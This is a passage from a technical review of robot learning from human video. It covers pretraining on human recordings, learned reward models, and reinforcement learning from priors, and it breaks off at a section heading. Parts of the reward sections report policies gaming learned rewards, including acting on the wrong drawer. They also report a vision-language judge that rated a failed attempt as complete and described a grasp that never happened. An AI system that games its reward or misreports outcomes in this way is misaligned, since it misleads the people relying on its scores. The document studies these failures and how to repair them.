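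The largest attempt so far, Dyna-2, used one million hours of human video. Ma and colleagues report a regular improvement in predicting robot actions before any robot-specific training, and better task performance after post-training. Errors don't compound when a model only predicts actions in a recording, so the evidence about control is the task performance, which came from policies that had also learned from robot data.

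### Wrists improve more than fingers

The studies so far measure success or overall error, which can hide differences between parts of a movement. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured wrist position, wrist rotation, and fingertip pose separately. They trained a VLA and a WAM on a fixed set of about 350 hours of robot recordings, plus 1% to 100% of a 1,848-hour pool of human video. They kept the number of training steps and the share of robot examples constant.

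Using all of the human video instead of 1% reduced the error in wrist position by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the WAM on recordings from a real two-handed robot, and by 14.6% and 9.6% on recordings from a simulated kitchen robot. Wrist rotation and finger pose showed no consistent improvement in either design. Yuan and colleagues suggest that tracking errors are small compared with a reach across the table but large compared with a slight turn of a finger. Human and robot fingers also need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object.

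This appears to conflict with *EgoScale*, in which a robot with 22-joint hands benefited greatly from human video, but the studies tested different things. In *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues compared pretraining with and without finger movements. Without them, the robot performed poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. *EgoStudy* tested whether additional human video improved the prediction of a robot's finger movements.

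The two studies also barely overlap in scale, since *EgoStudy* stops just below 2,000 hours and *EgoScale* starts at 1,000. *EgoStudy* also describes fingers by the position and orientation of their tips. Zheng and colleagues got inconsistent results with that format because small fingertip errors led to impossible joint angles. Finger skills may therefore need more video, a better format, or both.

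Yuan and colleagues also tested whether better predictions led to better control. After further training on the simulated kitchen robot, the VLA's success rate was 38.3% when it had used 1% of the human video and 43.8% when it had used all of it. For the WAM, the rates were 39.6% and 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 trials, so the VLA's successes rose from 92 to 105. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

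$$\sqrt{\frac{0.383\times0.617}{240}+\frac{0.438\times0.562}{240}}\approx0.045$$

The gain of 5.4 percentage points is only 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 14 points. If the extra video made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance in about 23% of such experiments. The WAM's gain of 5.8 points has an interval from about −3 to 15, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 20% of the time.

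Pooling the two designs gives 27 additional successes in 480 trials, and the corresponding probability is about 8%. An 80% chance of detecting gains of this size would have required 1,100 to 1,300 trials for each version of each policy. This calculation is slightly pessimistic because every version faced the same 24 tasks, and some of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty. But it also leaves out the variation between training runs. The results are compatible with either a modest benefit or no benefit.

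The papers also disagree about whether a WAM built on a smaller video generator benefits from more human video. In *EgoStudy*, the WAM benefited when it was built on a generator with 14 billion parameters, but struggled to benefit with Wan2.2, which has 5 billion. *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* found steady gains with Wan2.2, so the generator's size can't be the whole explanation. They also used far more video than *EgoStudy*, and mostly pretrained on it alone before introducing any robot data.

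### What robot data still has to supply

A policy trained only on human video has no experience with a robot's camera images or joint limits. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) examines how robot experience affects what a model can learn from people. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, pretraining on diverse robot data improves transfer from human video.

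One likely reason is that a network trained on a single robot may learn one set of responses for scenes with human hands and another for scenes with grippers, so that a skill learned from people never affects what the robot does. A network already trained to control many different arms is more likely to represent a reach the same way whichever body performs it.

*EgoStudy* offers indirect support. As the amount of human video grew, the VLA's internal features for human and robot scenes moved closer together. The WAM's features did not consistently do so, perhaps because a model that generates future frames has to represent whether they show a human or a robot. But this experiment varied the human data rather than the robot data, so it doesn't directly test Kareer and colleagues' finding.

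The robot data can be small if it closely matches the human data. After pretraining on human video, Zheng and colleagues added an intermediate stage in which people and a robot performed the same 344 tabletop tasks with matching cameras. This stage used about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot recordings. They then trained the robot to fold a shirt with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. The robot scored 0.88 out of 1, while versions that lacked either the large human dataset or the intermediate stage failed. It scored 0.55 on unscrewing bottle caps, with one robot demonstration per bottle. These scores include partial credit, for instance for folding the sleeves, although the main text calls them success rates.

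Robot training can also damage what the model learned from people. Most human video comes from a single head-mounted camera, while many robots also have wrist cameras. When Ma and colleagues added wrist views during robot training, one version of their model fell from 46.1% to about 34% with new backgrounds, but it did almost as well as before in the plain scene. The design that starts by generating video lost only 2.5 points when it used the wrist images as input, and it recovered most of that after further training on human video with wrist cameras.

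### New scenes, objects, bodies and tasks

The evidence that human video improves generalisation is strongest for scenes that look different from those in the robot demonstrations. On a real two-armed robot, Ma and colleagues compared their 50,000-hour model with the same design without human pretraining, using 50 robot demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the original tablecloth and lighting, average success was 87.5% with human video and 57.5% without it. When they changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, success was 67.5% with human video (27 of 40 trials) and 2.5% without it (1 of 40). That gap is too large to be due to chance. But in describing these trials, they don't mention the random changes to colour and brightness that worked so well in simulation, and a baseline trained with those changes might have coped much better.

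*HumanScale* reports a similarly large difference with new objects, 90% against 0%, but the result covers only three tasks, and the objects were new examples of kinds the robot had already handled. Like the tablecloth trials, this result shows that human video can stop a policy from depending on the exact appearance of its robot demonstrations.

There is less evidence about transfer to new robot bodies. Zheng and colleagues transferred their model to a smaller humanoid with three-fingered hands, and human pretraining improved success by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks. The model was first trained on data from that humanoid, so human video made the new body easier to learn but did not replace data from it. *Open-HumanWAM* includes a stricter test, in which a model controlled a simulated robot that appeared nowhere in its training data. Trained on 14,618 hours of recordings from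 other robots, the model succeeded 11.5% of the time. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised this to 13.9%, so most of this ability came from the robot recordings.

The same model attempted 20 real tasks without demonstrations of them, guided by an instruction and a picture of the desired result. It succeeded in 40 of 200 trials (20.0%) when trained on robot recordings alone, and in 61 of 200 (30.5%) when human video was added. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The tasks were new only in a limited sense, since the robot recordings already included many examples of placing, folding and inserting things.

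Results varied widely by task, with only ten trials each. Success at shaking a bottle rose from 60% to 90%, but success at lifting a block fell from 80% to 30%. Human clips made up about three quarters of the training examples, and Ma and colleagues suspected that this left the robot's own data with too little influence. When they drew half of every batch from each source, success on the ten harder tasks rose from 19% to 27%, but success on the ten easier ones fell from 42% to 31%, leaving the overall average slightly lower.

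Results on drawer tasks show how much a few demonstrations from the robot itself still matter. In the tablecloth trials, a robot with 50 demonstrations of putting things away in a drawer succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts under the changed conditions. On a different robot and without robot demonstrations, the model trained on the full human dataset opened a drawer in 1 of 10 attempts, and it never opened one and put something inside.

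## Rewards learned from human recordings

A video of someone opening a drawer shows the result a robot should achieve, even if no program can turn the hand's motion into robot commands. Researchers use such recordings to build a reward that rises as the scene gets closer to the person's goal, and leave the robot to find its own movements. This avoids part of the embodiment gap, because an open drawer looks much the same whether a person or a robot opened it. But a robot trained this way will learn to seek whatever situations score highest, including ones that nobody recorded.

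### Bonuses for bringing objects together

Many household tasks have preconditions. To slice a tomato, for example, an agent needs a knife in its hand and preferably a board nearby. In *Shaping embodied agent behavior with activity-context priors from egocentric video*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2021) extracted object pairings like these from EPIC-Kitchens, 55 hours of first-person video of people cooking.

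Their program finds the objects that hands are touching in each frame and ignores everything in the background. If one hand holds a knife and the other steadies a tomato, the frame counts towards that pair. With $S_v(i,j)$ as the fraction of frames in clip $v$ that contain the pair, the compatibility of object $i$ with object $j$ is

$$\phi(i,j)=\frac{\sum_v S_v(i,j)}{\sum_v\sum_{k\ne i}S_v(i,k)}$$

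A value of 0.3 for knife and tomato means that 30% of the knife's recorded pairings were with tomatoes. The program then matches the object names in the video to those in the simulator by similarity of meaning.

During training, the agent keeps a list $M(o)$ for each object $o$. It contains whatever the agent is holding and anything it has put down within half a metre of $o$. The first time the agent successfully performs a particular interaction with $o$, it earns

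$$R_\phi=\sum_{o'\in M(o)}\phi(o',o)$$

and repeating the interaction earns nothing. If the compatibility of board with tomato is 0.2, slicing the tomato earns 0.5 with the knife in hand and the board placed beside it, and 0.3 without the board. The total reward is $R_{\text{task}}+\lambda R_\phi$, where the task itself pays 10 at the goal and −0.01 at every other step.

Nagarajan and Grauman trained agents in 25 simulated kitchens and tested them in five new ones. One baseline had only the task reward, and another also had statistics about which objects tend to be near each other. Two more received a bonus, one for visiting new objects and the other for any successful interaction. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

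| Task | Task reward only | Layout statistics | Bonus for visiting objects | Bonus for any interaction | Bonus from video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put food in the fridge | 12 | 14 | 5 | 11 | 26 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Heat a pan on the stove | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Wash an object in the sink | 35 | 35 | 43 | 19 | 53 |
| Slice food | 30 | 36 | 29 | 26 | 36 |
| Put food in a pan | 22 | 26 | 33 | 19 | 26 |
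| Throw something away | 14 | 20 | 25 | 2 | 13 |

The video bonus helped most on tasks that need several interactions in the right order. On the last two tasks, which mostly involve carrying one object to one place, rewarding the agent for looking around worked better.

To see how much of this came from human video, the researchers kept the bonus but changed the source of the compatibility scores. Giving every pair the same score worked almost as well for heating a pan (12%), so the pairings contributed little there. Scores based on which objects appear together in still images worked better for the fridge task (33%). On the drawer task, two ways of scoring the video reached 11% and 12%, while no other source got above 2%. These success rates don't account for accidents, and the bonus doesn't penalize damage.

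### Distance to a picture of the goal

Object pairings are too coarse to guide an arm through one continuous movement. VIP, whose visual features appeared in the earlier comparison of encoders, provides a reward at every step from nothing more than a picture of the desired result. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained it on Ego4D without using any action labels or descriptions. If $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the goal image and $d_t=\lVert f(o_t)-f(g)\rVert$ the distance between the current image and the goal in feature space, the reward for one step is

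$$R(o_t,o_{t+1})=d_t-d_{t+1}$$

Suppose the drawer is shut in the first frame, half open in the second and fully open in the third, and these frames are at distances of 6, 3.5 and 0.5 from the goal image. The robot receives a reward of 2.5 for the first step and 3 for the second. If the drawer slides shut again from halfway, the reward is -2.5.

Now suppose another encoder puts the half-open frame at distance 7, because the arm covers the handle. The rewards become −1 and 6.5. The total is still 5.5, but a planner that looks only one step ahead would never start pulling.

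VIP's training is meant to prevent such bumps. It treats each stretch of video as an attempt to reach its own last frame, and minimises

$$L=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[d_0]+\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\,1+\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t}\bigr]$$

for frames before the goal. The first term pulls the opening frame towards the last one. The second is large when a step brings the scene no closer to the goal. With $\gamma=0.98$, moving from distance 3 to distance 2 gives an exponential of 0.96, while staying at 3 gives 2.56. Because the exponential penalises a stalled step more than it credits a big jump, the loss favours distances that shrink evenly through the clip. (The final loss printed in the paper gives the two distances in the exponent the opposite signs, which conflicts with its own derivation.)

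Ma and colleagues first used the reward with a planner that tries out many action sequences in a simulated kitchen. With VIP, the planner solved about 30% of tasks, and about 44% when it could try more sequences. With other encoders, including R3M, trying more sequences often lowered the success rate. The planner had found movements that reduced the distance in feature space without advancing the task, which Ma and colleagues call reward hacking.

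The VIP experiments on a real arm used about 20 demonstrations per task and weighted behaviour cloning so that steps with higher VIP rewards counted more. Compared with ordinary cloning on the same features, success rose from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. Each success rate comes from only ten trials.

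The same experiment gives some rare evidence about dangerous movements. When the researchers trained the encoder on the robot demonstrations alone, the policies never succeeded, and the arm's hardware safety check almost always stopped them to prevent damage. Human video evidently kept the policies away from such movements in this experiment, although the researchers don't report exactly how many times the check stopped them.

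### Adding a reward without changing the goal

Used by itself, VIP's reward replaces the task, so any error in the features becomes part of what the robot is trying to achieve. A designer who has a reliable but infrequent reward can add the learned one to it instead. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the negative of VIP's distance, and adds

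$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is set to zero after the attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the robot's starting state, so it shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

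For example, a gripper can be either away from a drawer handle, with potential 0, or on it, with potential 10. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$, and opening the drawer gives a reward of 20 and ends the attempt. Shaping adds $0.9\times10-0=9$ when the gripper reaches the handle and $0.9\times0-10=-10$ when it lets go. The discounted sum for the round trip is $9+0.9\times(-10)=0$, so the robot gains nothing by repeating it. Going to the handle and opening the drawer has a discounted return of 18 with or without shaping.

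If a plain bonus of 9 for every arrival at the handle replaces the shaping term, opening the drawer straight away is worth $9+0.9\times20=27$. Repeatedly touching the handle and letting go forever is worth $9/(1-0.81)\approx47$, so the best policy never opens the drawer.

Similarly, agents in Nagarajan and Grauman's experiments that received a bonus for any interaction learned to pick objects up and put them down again. They succeeded at throwing things away 2% of the time, compared with 14% for agents without the bonus. The video-based bonus isn't potential-based either. Agents receive it only once per interaction, which prevents them from collecting it endlessly but still allows detours. With $\lambda=1$, a bonus of 0.5 offsets the time penalty for 50 extra steps.

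Ma and colleagues point out that VIP's reward splits into a potential-based shaping term and a small reward for being near the goal image. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for that small reward, but the small reward is computed from the same features as the potential. If those features place a shut drawer hidden behind the arm close to the goal image, shaping does not correct the error. Because the guarantee covers only the best policy, a bad potential can still slow learning or lead the robot into collisions along the way.

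### Combining policy, value and success priors

*Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*, or RLFP, uses VIP in the safer way, as a potential added to a separate judgement of success. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a robot three priors. One suggests actions, one estimates how close the current state is to the goal, and one decides whether the task is complete. The reward is

$$r=100\,M_R+\gamma M_V(s')-M_V(s)$$

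where $M_R$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and $M_V$ is VIP's estimate. On the real robot, the vision-language model GPT-4V judged success from the final image. It also wrote a short program for each task, built from ready-made commands such as "move to" and "grasp", which supplied the suggested actions.

The method penalizes the learning policy for departing from these suggestions and also trains it to imitate its own successful attempts. Unlike the shaping term, the penalty can change which policy is best, as in the push-latch example. Ye and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting bias. To make exploration safer, they had the robot follow the program alone for its first ten attempts. After that, the critic chose at each step between the program's action and the learned one.

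The real-robot tests covered five tasks, including opening a door and unscrewing a bottle cap. The program alone succeeded in 22% of trials. After at most an hour of practice per task, the learned policies succeeded in 86%, with ten trials for each task. A standard algorithm with hand-designed rewards and no priors never succeeded. The learned door policy corrected a fault in the program, which pulled before it had gripped the handle. But the comparison adds all the priors at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from VIP's human video.

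The method also depends on the judge's accuracy, because the shaping guarantee applies to whatever success signal the judge gives, right or wrong. In a check of 20 attempts per task, GPT-4V made no errors on four tasks, but it had a 25% false-positive rate on watering plants because it had trouble judging which way the spout pointed. It often failed on simulated images, so the simulated experiments used the simulator's true success signal instead.

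### Preferences inferred from play

The rewards so far describe a result, but people also differ in how they prefer to reach it. In a game with slippery ground, a beginner may avoid the pits while an experienced player races past them. Some researchers have built rewards from human reactions that can reveal such preferences, such as drivers' pulse and smiles. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, instead infer preferences from a few recordings of play and use them to change the style of an agent that already plays well.

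Their reward model $R_\psi$ scores short sequences of states and actions. It trains on pairs, one from the recorded player and one from the agent, and minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(R_\psi(\tau_{\text{player}})-R_\psi(\tau_{\text{agent}})\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 2 for the player's sequence reduces it to 0.13. Nobody has to state a preference, because the method assumes that whatever the player did is preferable to what the agent did.

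Liu and colleagues found that training directly on this reward often made the agent forget how to play. On one simulated running task, the original agent earned 105 points under the ordinary reward. After direct training, the agent scored 105 points below the player it was supposed to resemble. They made two corrections. First, they subtract the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same states, so that the reward concentrates on what the agent has yet to learn. Second, they shift gradually from the game's reward to the calibrated one:

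$$R=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{game}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{calibrated}}$$

with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 during training. The gap on the running task shrank to 0.9 points, and the full method came closest to the target on 17 of 21 tasks.

However, the experiments didn't use recordings of people. For the running and walking tasks, the "human" data came from agents trained with altered rewards, with ten episodes for each style. For two Atari games, the researchers grouped episodes from a public collection of replays by artificial agents. The results show that the method can copy a style from little data, but real players are less consistent than a trained agent, and some of their actions are mistakes rather than preferences.

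### Scoring failed attempts

A robot that is still learning fails most of the time, so a reward model has to score failures correctly, but human recordings mostly show successes. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences on 17 simulated tasks that were new to the reward models. They first checked whether rewards rose steadily during successful demonstrations. Then they collected failures, near misses and successes from policies in training, and checked whether each model ranked them in that order. In both tests, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

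| Reward model | Source of its training | Progress in successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | EPIC-Kitchens video | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| LIV, trained further | The same, plus 100 robot demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| RoboCLIP | Instructional web videos | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VLC | A pretrained model plus 100 robot demonstrations | 0.64 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND | 100 robot demonstrations and a large robot collection | 0.83 | 0.82 |

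LIV, which learned from kitchen video, gave no useful reward for these robots and tended to score failures above successes. VLC is more worrying because it did fairly well on successful demonstrations but still ranked worse attempts above better ones, which a test on successes alone would have missed.

ReWiND creates failures by playing successful videos backwards. Its reward model learns to predict the fraction of the demonstration completed, which is $t/T$ at frame $t$ of $T$. In a ten-frame video of a drawer opening, ReWiND might stop at frame 6 and append frames 5, 4 and 3. The targets then rise to 0.6 and fall to 0.3 as the drawer closes. The model also learns to output zero when the instruction doesn't match the video. Without rewinding, its ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

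An hour of practice with ReWiND's reward raised average success on five tasks with a real two-armed robot from 12% to 68%, while VLC's reward raised it only from 8% to 10%. A person still supplied a bonus for each success and reset the scene. Zhang and colleagues also found that the reward didn't help when the initial policy confidently performed the wrong task.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot episodes, with human-checked scores from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Google's Gemini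 Robotics-ER 1.5, trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.91. In a smaller version of their model, leaving out the artificial failures raised the error from 0.85 to 1.45.

The differences also appeared on a real robot arm, where Lee and colleagues trained the same starting policy with three sources of reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Open a drawer | Move a toy monkey |
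|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10% | 5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 80% | 50% |
| Human judge | 90% | 75% |

Gemini gave one attempt 5 out of 5 although the gripper had missed the handle and the drawer was still shut. When asked to describe the video, it described a firm grasp and a pull, neither of which had happened. It gave only 2 to another attempt that did open the drawer. Such errors harm learning by reinforcing failures and discouraging successes.

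### How policies exploit a learned reward

Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse because it searches for behavior that scores highly. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy can move into states unlike those in the demonstrations and exploit accidental correlations in the reward. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But the way a policy fails can change as its success rate rises, and the success rate alone doesn't show this.

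*CriticHack* (2026) used the reward model from *Robometer* (2026), which learns by comparing recordings, to fine-tune a policy to open a drawer. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the reward model scored successes above failures, so both of the usual checks passed. But the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The same thing happened with RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model, and the effect also appeared on a physical robot.

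This happens because making one kind of attempt more likely makes others less likely. Suppose that opening the right drawer scores 0.9, opening the wrong one scores 0.6, and doing nothing scores 0.1. If the starting policy does these 30%, 10% and 60% of the time, its average score is 0.39. Training initially makes every outcome above that average more common, including opening the wrong drawer. Some of the attempts that would have achieved nothing now succeed, while others open the wrong drawer. In a kitchen, a robot that fails to move is usually less dangerous than one that pulls on the wrong thing.

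Because the effect depends on how the reward model scores the starting policy's own attempts, engineers can test for it before any training. *CriticHack* also describes a repair that needs no human labels. A program redraws each recording with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scores it again, so an attempt on the wrong drawer appears to have achieved nothing. The repair removed the increase in wrong-object behaviour on both tasks tested and on the real robot. It wouldn't catch a robot that opens the right drawer but cracks its front panel, since the damaged object is the one named in the instruction.

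## Reinforcement learning that starts from a prior

A policy cloned from 50 demonstrations of opening a drawer will fail on some drawers, and practice with a reward can improve it. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the policy already sometimes produces, and each update changes the same network that stores what the robot learned from people. Designers must therefore decide how much of the prior to protect while the robot practises.

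### What a penalty for leaving the prior allows

One common form of protection is the Kullback-Leibler penalty from the first section, which the best VPT agent in Minecraft also needed. Its strength, called $\lambda$ there, is written $\beta$ here. For a single decision, let $\pi_0$ be the prior policy and $Q(a)$ the estimated value of action $a$. The new policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$F(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

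To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_0(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $Q(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. Each action's new probability is therefore proportional to its prior probability times $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$. In a task with many decisions, the same rule holds at every step if $Q$ includes the rewards and penalties still to come.

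Suppose the robot faces a drawer with a push latch. Its cloned policy pulls with probability 0.90, lifts with probability 0.09 and presses with probability 0.01. Only pressing opens it, so pressing has value 1 and the other actions have value 0.

| Policy | Pull | Lift | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Best policy with $\beta=1$ | 88.5% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Best policy with $\beta=0.25$ | 58.6% | 5.9% | 35.5% |
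| Best policy with $\beta=0.1$ | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 99.6% |

If the prior probability of pressing were zero, it would stay zero for every positive $\beta$, because the formula multiplies by the prior. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, but a probability of one in a million is nearly as bad. The formula assumes the values are known, but a robot has to press at least once to find out that pressing works.

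The same penalty also limits reckless exploration. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.01 to a sideways jerk that would crack the drawer front, and the probability of lifting falls to 0.08 to compensate. If the critic wrongly values the jerk at 1, the best policy presses and jerks 2.6% of the time each at $\beta=1$, and 26% of the time each at $\beta=0.25$. The two actions have the same prior probability and estimated value, so no setting of $\beta$ can favour one over the other. Ma and colleagues point out that in language model training, too, one penalty controls both the policy's stability and its freedom to explore.

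### How the first updates can erase a skill

Without any such protection, a robot can lose a skill before it can use it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can already pick up and place a cylinder but must first learn to open a drawer. At the start of practice, the robot sees only the shut drawer. The updates that teach it to pull also change parameters it uses for grasping, and it gets no experience with the cylinder to correct the damage. By the time the drawer opens, the robot has to learn to grasp again.

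This can happen even if the clone is fairly good at every stage. Suppose it takes 50 correct decisions to open the drawer, and the clone gets each one right 95% of the time. If one mistake ends the attempt, the robot reaches the cylinder in $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of attempts. Nearly all the early updates then come from the drawer stage.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. The starting policy could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as badly as learning from scratch, so already having those two skills barely helped. When the researchers added a penalty for forgetting, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

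The penalty uses a set $B$ of stored situations from the earlier training and keeps the new policy close to the old one in them:

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]$$

Another method, kickstarting, applies the same penalty in the situations the robot is currently visiting. On the four-stage task it failed completely, because it also preserved the policy's useless behaviour with the hammer. In NetHack, a dungeon game, it worked best. The starting policy there scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made the policy worse, while kickstarting raised the score above 10,000. A designer therefore has to choose both where a penalty applies and how strong it is.

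The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. This penalty puts the old policy first, so it mainly penalizes the new policy for dropping actions that the old one used. In the latch example, the probability of pressing becomes 10% at $\beta=1$ and 75% at $\beta=0.25$, compared with 2.7% and 35.5% when the new policy comes first. If the penalty is weak enough, even an action with prior probability zero can become likely.

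None of these starting policies came from people. The NetHack policy, for instance, was trained to imitate a rule-based program on 115 billion of its moves. The mechanism doesn't depend on where the skill came from, but how much is lost may depend on the network. Ma and colleagues cite 2026 studies in which large vision-language-action models forgot little as they learned new tasks. In one of them, this required a large pretrained model, a method that changes few parameters, and learning from the policy's own fresh attempts. Removing any one of these made training collapse.

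### What the learner keeps

Penalties on the policy are only one way to preserve a prior. Mu and Su explain that demonstrations can also serve as experience, regularisation, reference or curriculum while the robot practises. The best-known methods differ mainly in what they carry over into reinforcement learning.

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD; Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) keeps human demonstrations permanently in the agent's replay buffer, the stored experience it trains on. It also trains the critic to score the demonstrator's action above the alternatives by a fixed margin. Over the first million steps, DQfD outperformed a strong agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 Atari games. The other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up.

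Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) simplified this with RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data). The agent starts from random parameters and draws half of every training batch from the offline data and half from its own attempts. It also updates its networks many times for each step it takes, and normalises the critic's internal signals to prevent extreme value estimates for actions missing from the data. *TMRL* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used RLPD as a baseline on two simulated tasks that the offline data did not cover. RLPD reached 100% success on the shorter task but made almost no progress on the longer one. The robot learned from the offline data but explored by adding random noise to its actions, which rarely produces a long sequence of correct movements.

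DAPG (demonstration-augmented policy gradient) keeps imitating during practice. At update $k$, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) changed the policy in the direction

$$g_k=\sum_{\text{practice}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;+\;w_k\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The first sum makes actions more likely if their advantage $A$ is positive, meaning they turned out better than expected. The second sum is behaviour cloning. Its weight $w_k$ contains a factor $\lambda_1^k$ with $\lambda_1$ below 1, so the influence of the demonstrations fades during training. With $\lambda_1=0.95$, that factor falls to 0.08 after 50 updates. The demonstrations therefore keep the hand near useful movements early on without preventing it from improving on them later. With 25 human demonstrations, a simulated robot hand learned to open a door reliably after 4.7 hours of simulated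 practice. Without them, it needed 16.2 hours, even with a more informative reward.

Cal-QL keeps the policy from getting worse during fine-tuning by correcting the critic's value estimates. Critics trained on recordings tend to overrate actions that the recordings don't contain, so many offline methods push those estimates down. This can leave every estimate far too low. For example, if a cloned reach for the handle is really worth 0.8 but the critic estimates 0.1, and the robot then tries a clumsy nudge that proves to be worth 0.2, the policy will switch to the nudge even though the reach is better. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) stopped the downward push at the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the recordings. If that value is 0.6, the critic still rates the reach above the nudge. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks.

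Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses two policies, an existing guide and a learner. The guide controls the start of each attempt, and the learner finishes it. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier, until it controls the whole attempt without the guide.

In the first section's ten-decision drawer, a random agent has a one-in-five chance of choosing correctly at each decision and needs almost 10 million attempts on average. If a perfect guide makes the first nine decisions, the learner needs about five attempts to get the last one right. The guide then makes only the first eight, and so on. The whole task takes about 50 attempts, provided the learner doesn't forget the later steps. Uchendu and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which the experience needed grows polynomially with task length instead of exponentially. The learner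 wouldn't get this speedup from a guide that never reaches the handle.

### When the same choice helps and hurts

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues tested whether it is best to keep as much of the prior as possible, as these successes might suggest. They switched one part of the prior on or off while leaving the others unchanged, using a standard set of offline datasets for simulated robot hands, kitchen tasks, mazes and walking robots.

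They made three kinds of comparison:

- **Starting networks.** With the offline data always available, they compared agents that started from networks trained on it with agents that started from random ones.
- **Conservative values.** They kept or removed Cal-QL's downward pressure on the critic during practice.
- **Old recordings.** They kept the offline dataset in the replay buffer or discarded it.

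Each choice helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The choices also interacted, so a designer can't settle each one separately. Whether conservative values helped could depend on whether the old recordings were still in the buffer, and vice versa.

Ma and colleagues attribute the reversals to how well the prior matches the task. This is plausible, but the evidence for the reversals is stronger than the evidence for their cause, because the experiments don't vary the match while holding the task fixed. The comparison of starting networks also switched the policy and the critic together, so a good policy paired with a misleading critic could look like a bad prior.

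They recommend that engineers check whether the prior is still helping during training, for example by tracking how much the recordings overlap with what the robot now encounters, but acknowledge that no general tool for this exists. A robot that relies less on its prior after each failure would also need many failures to learn from, which is a problem if some cause damage.

### Whether to pretrain the critic

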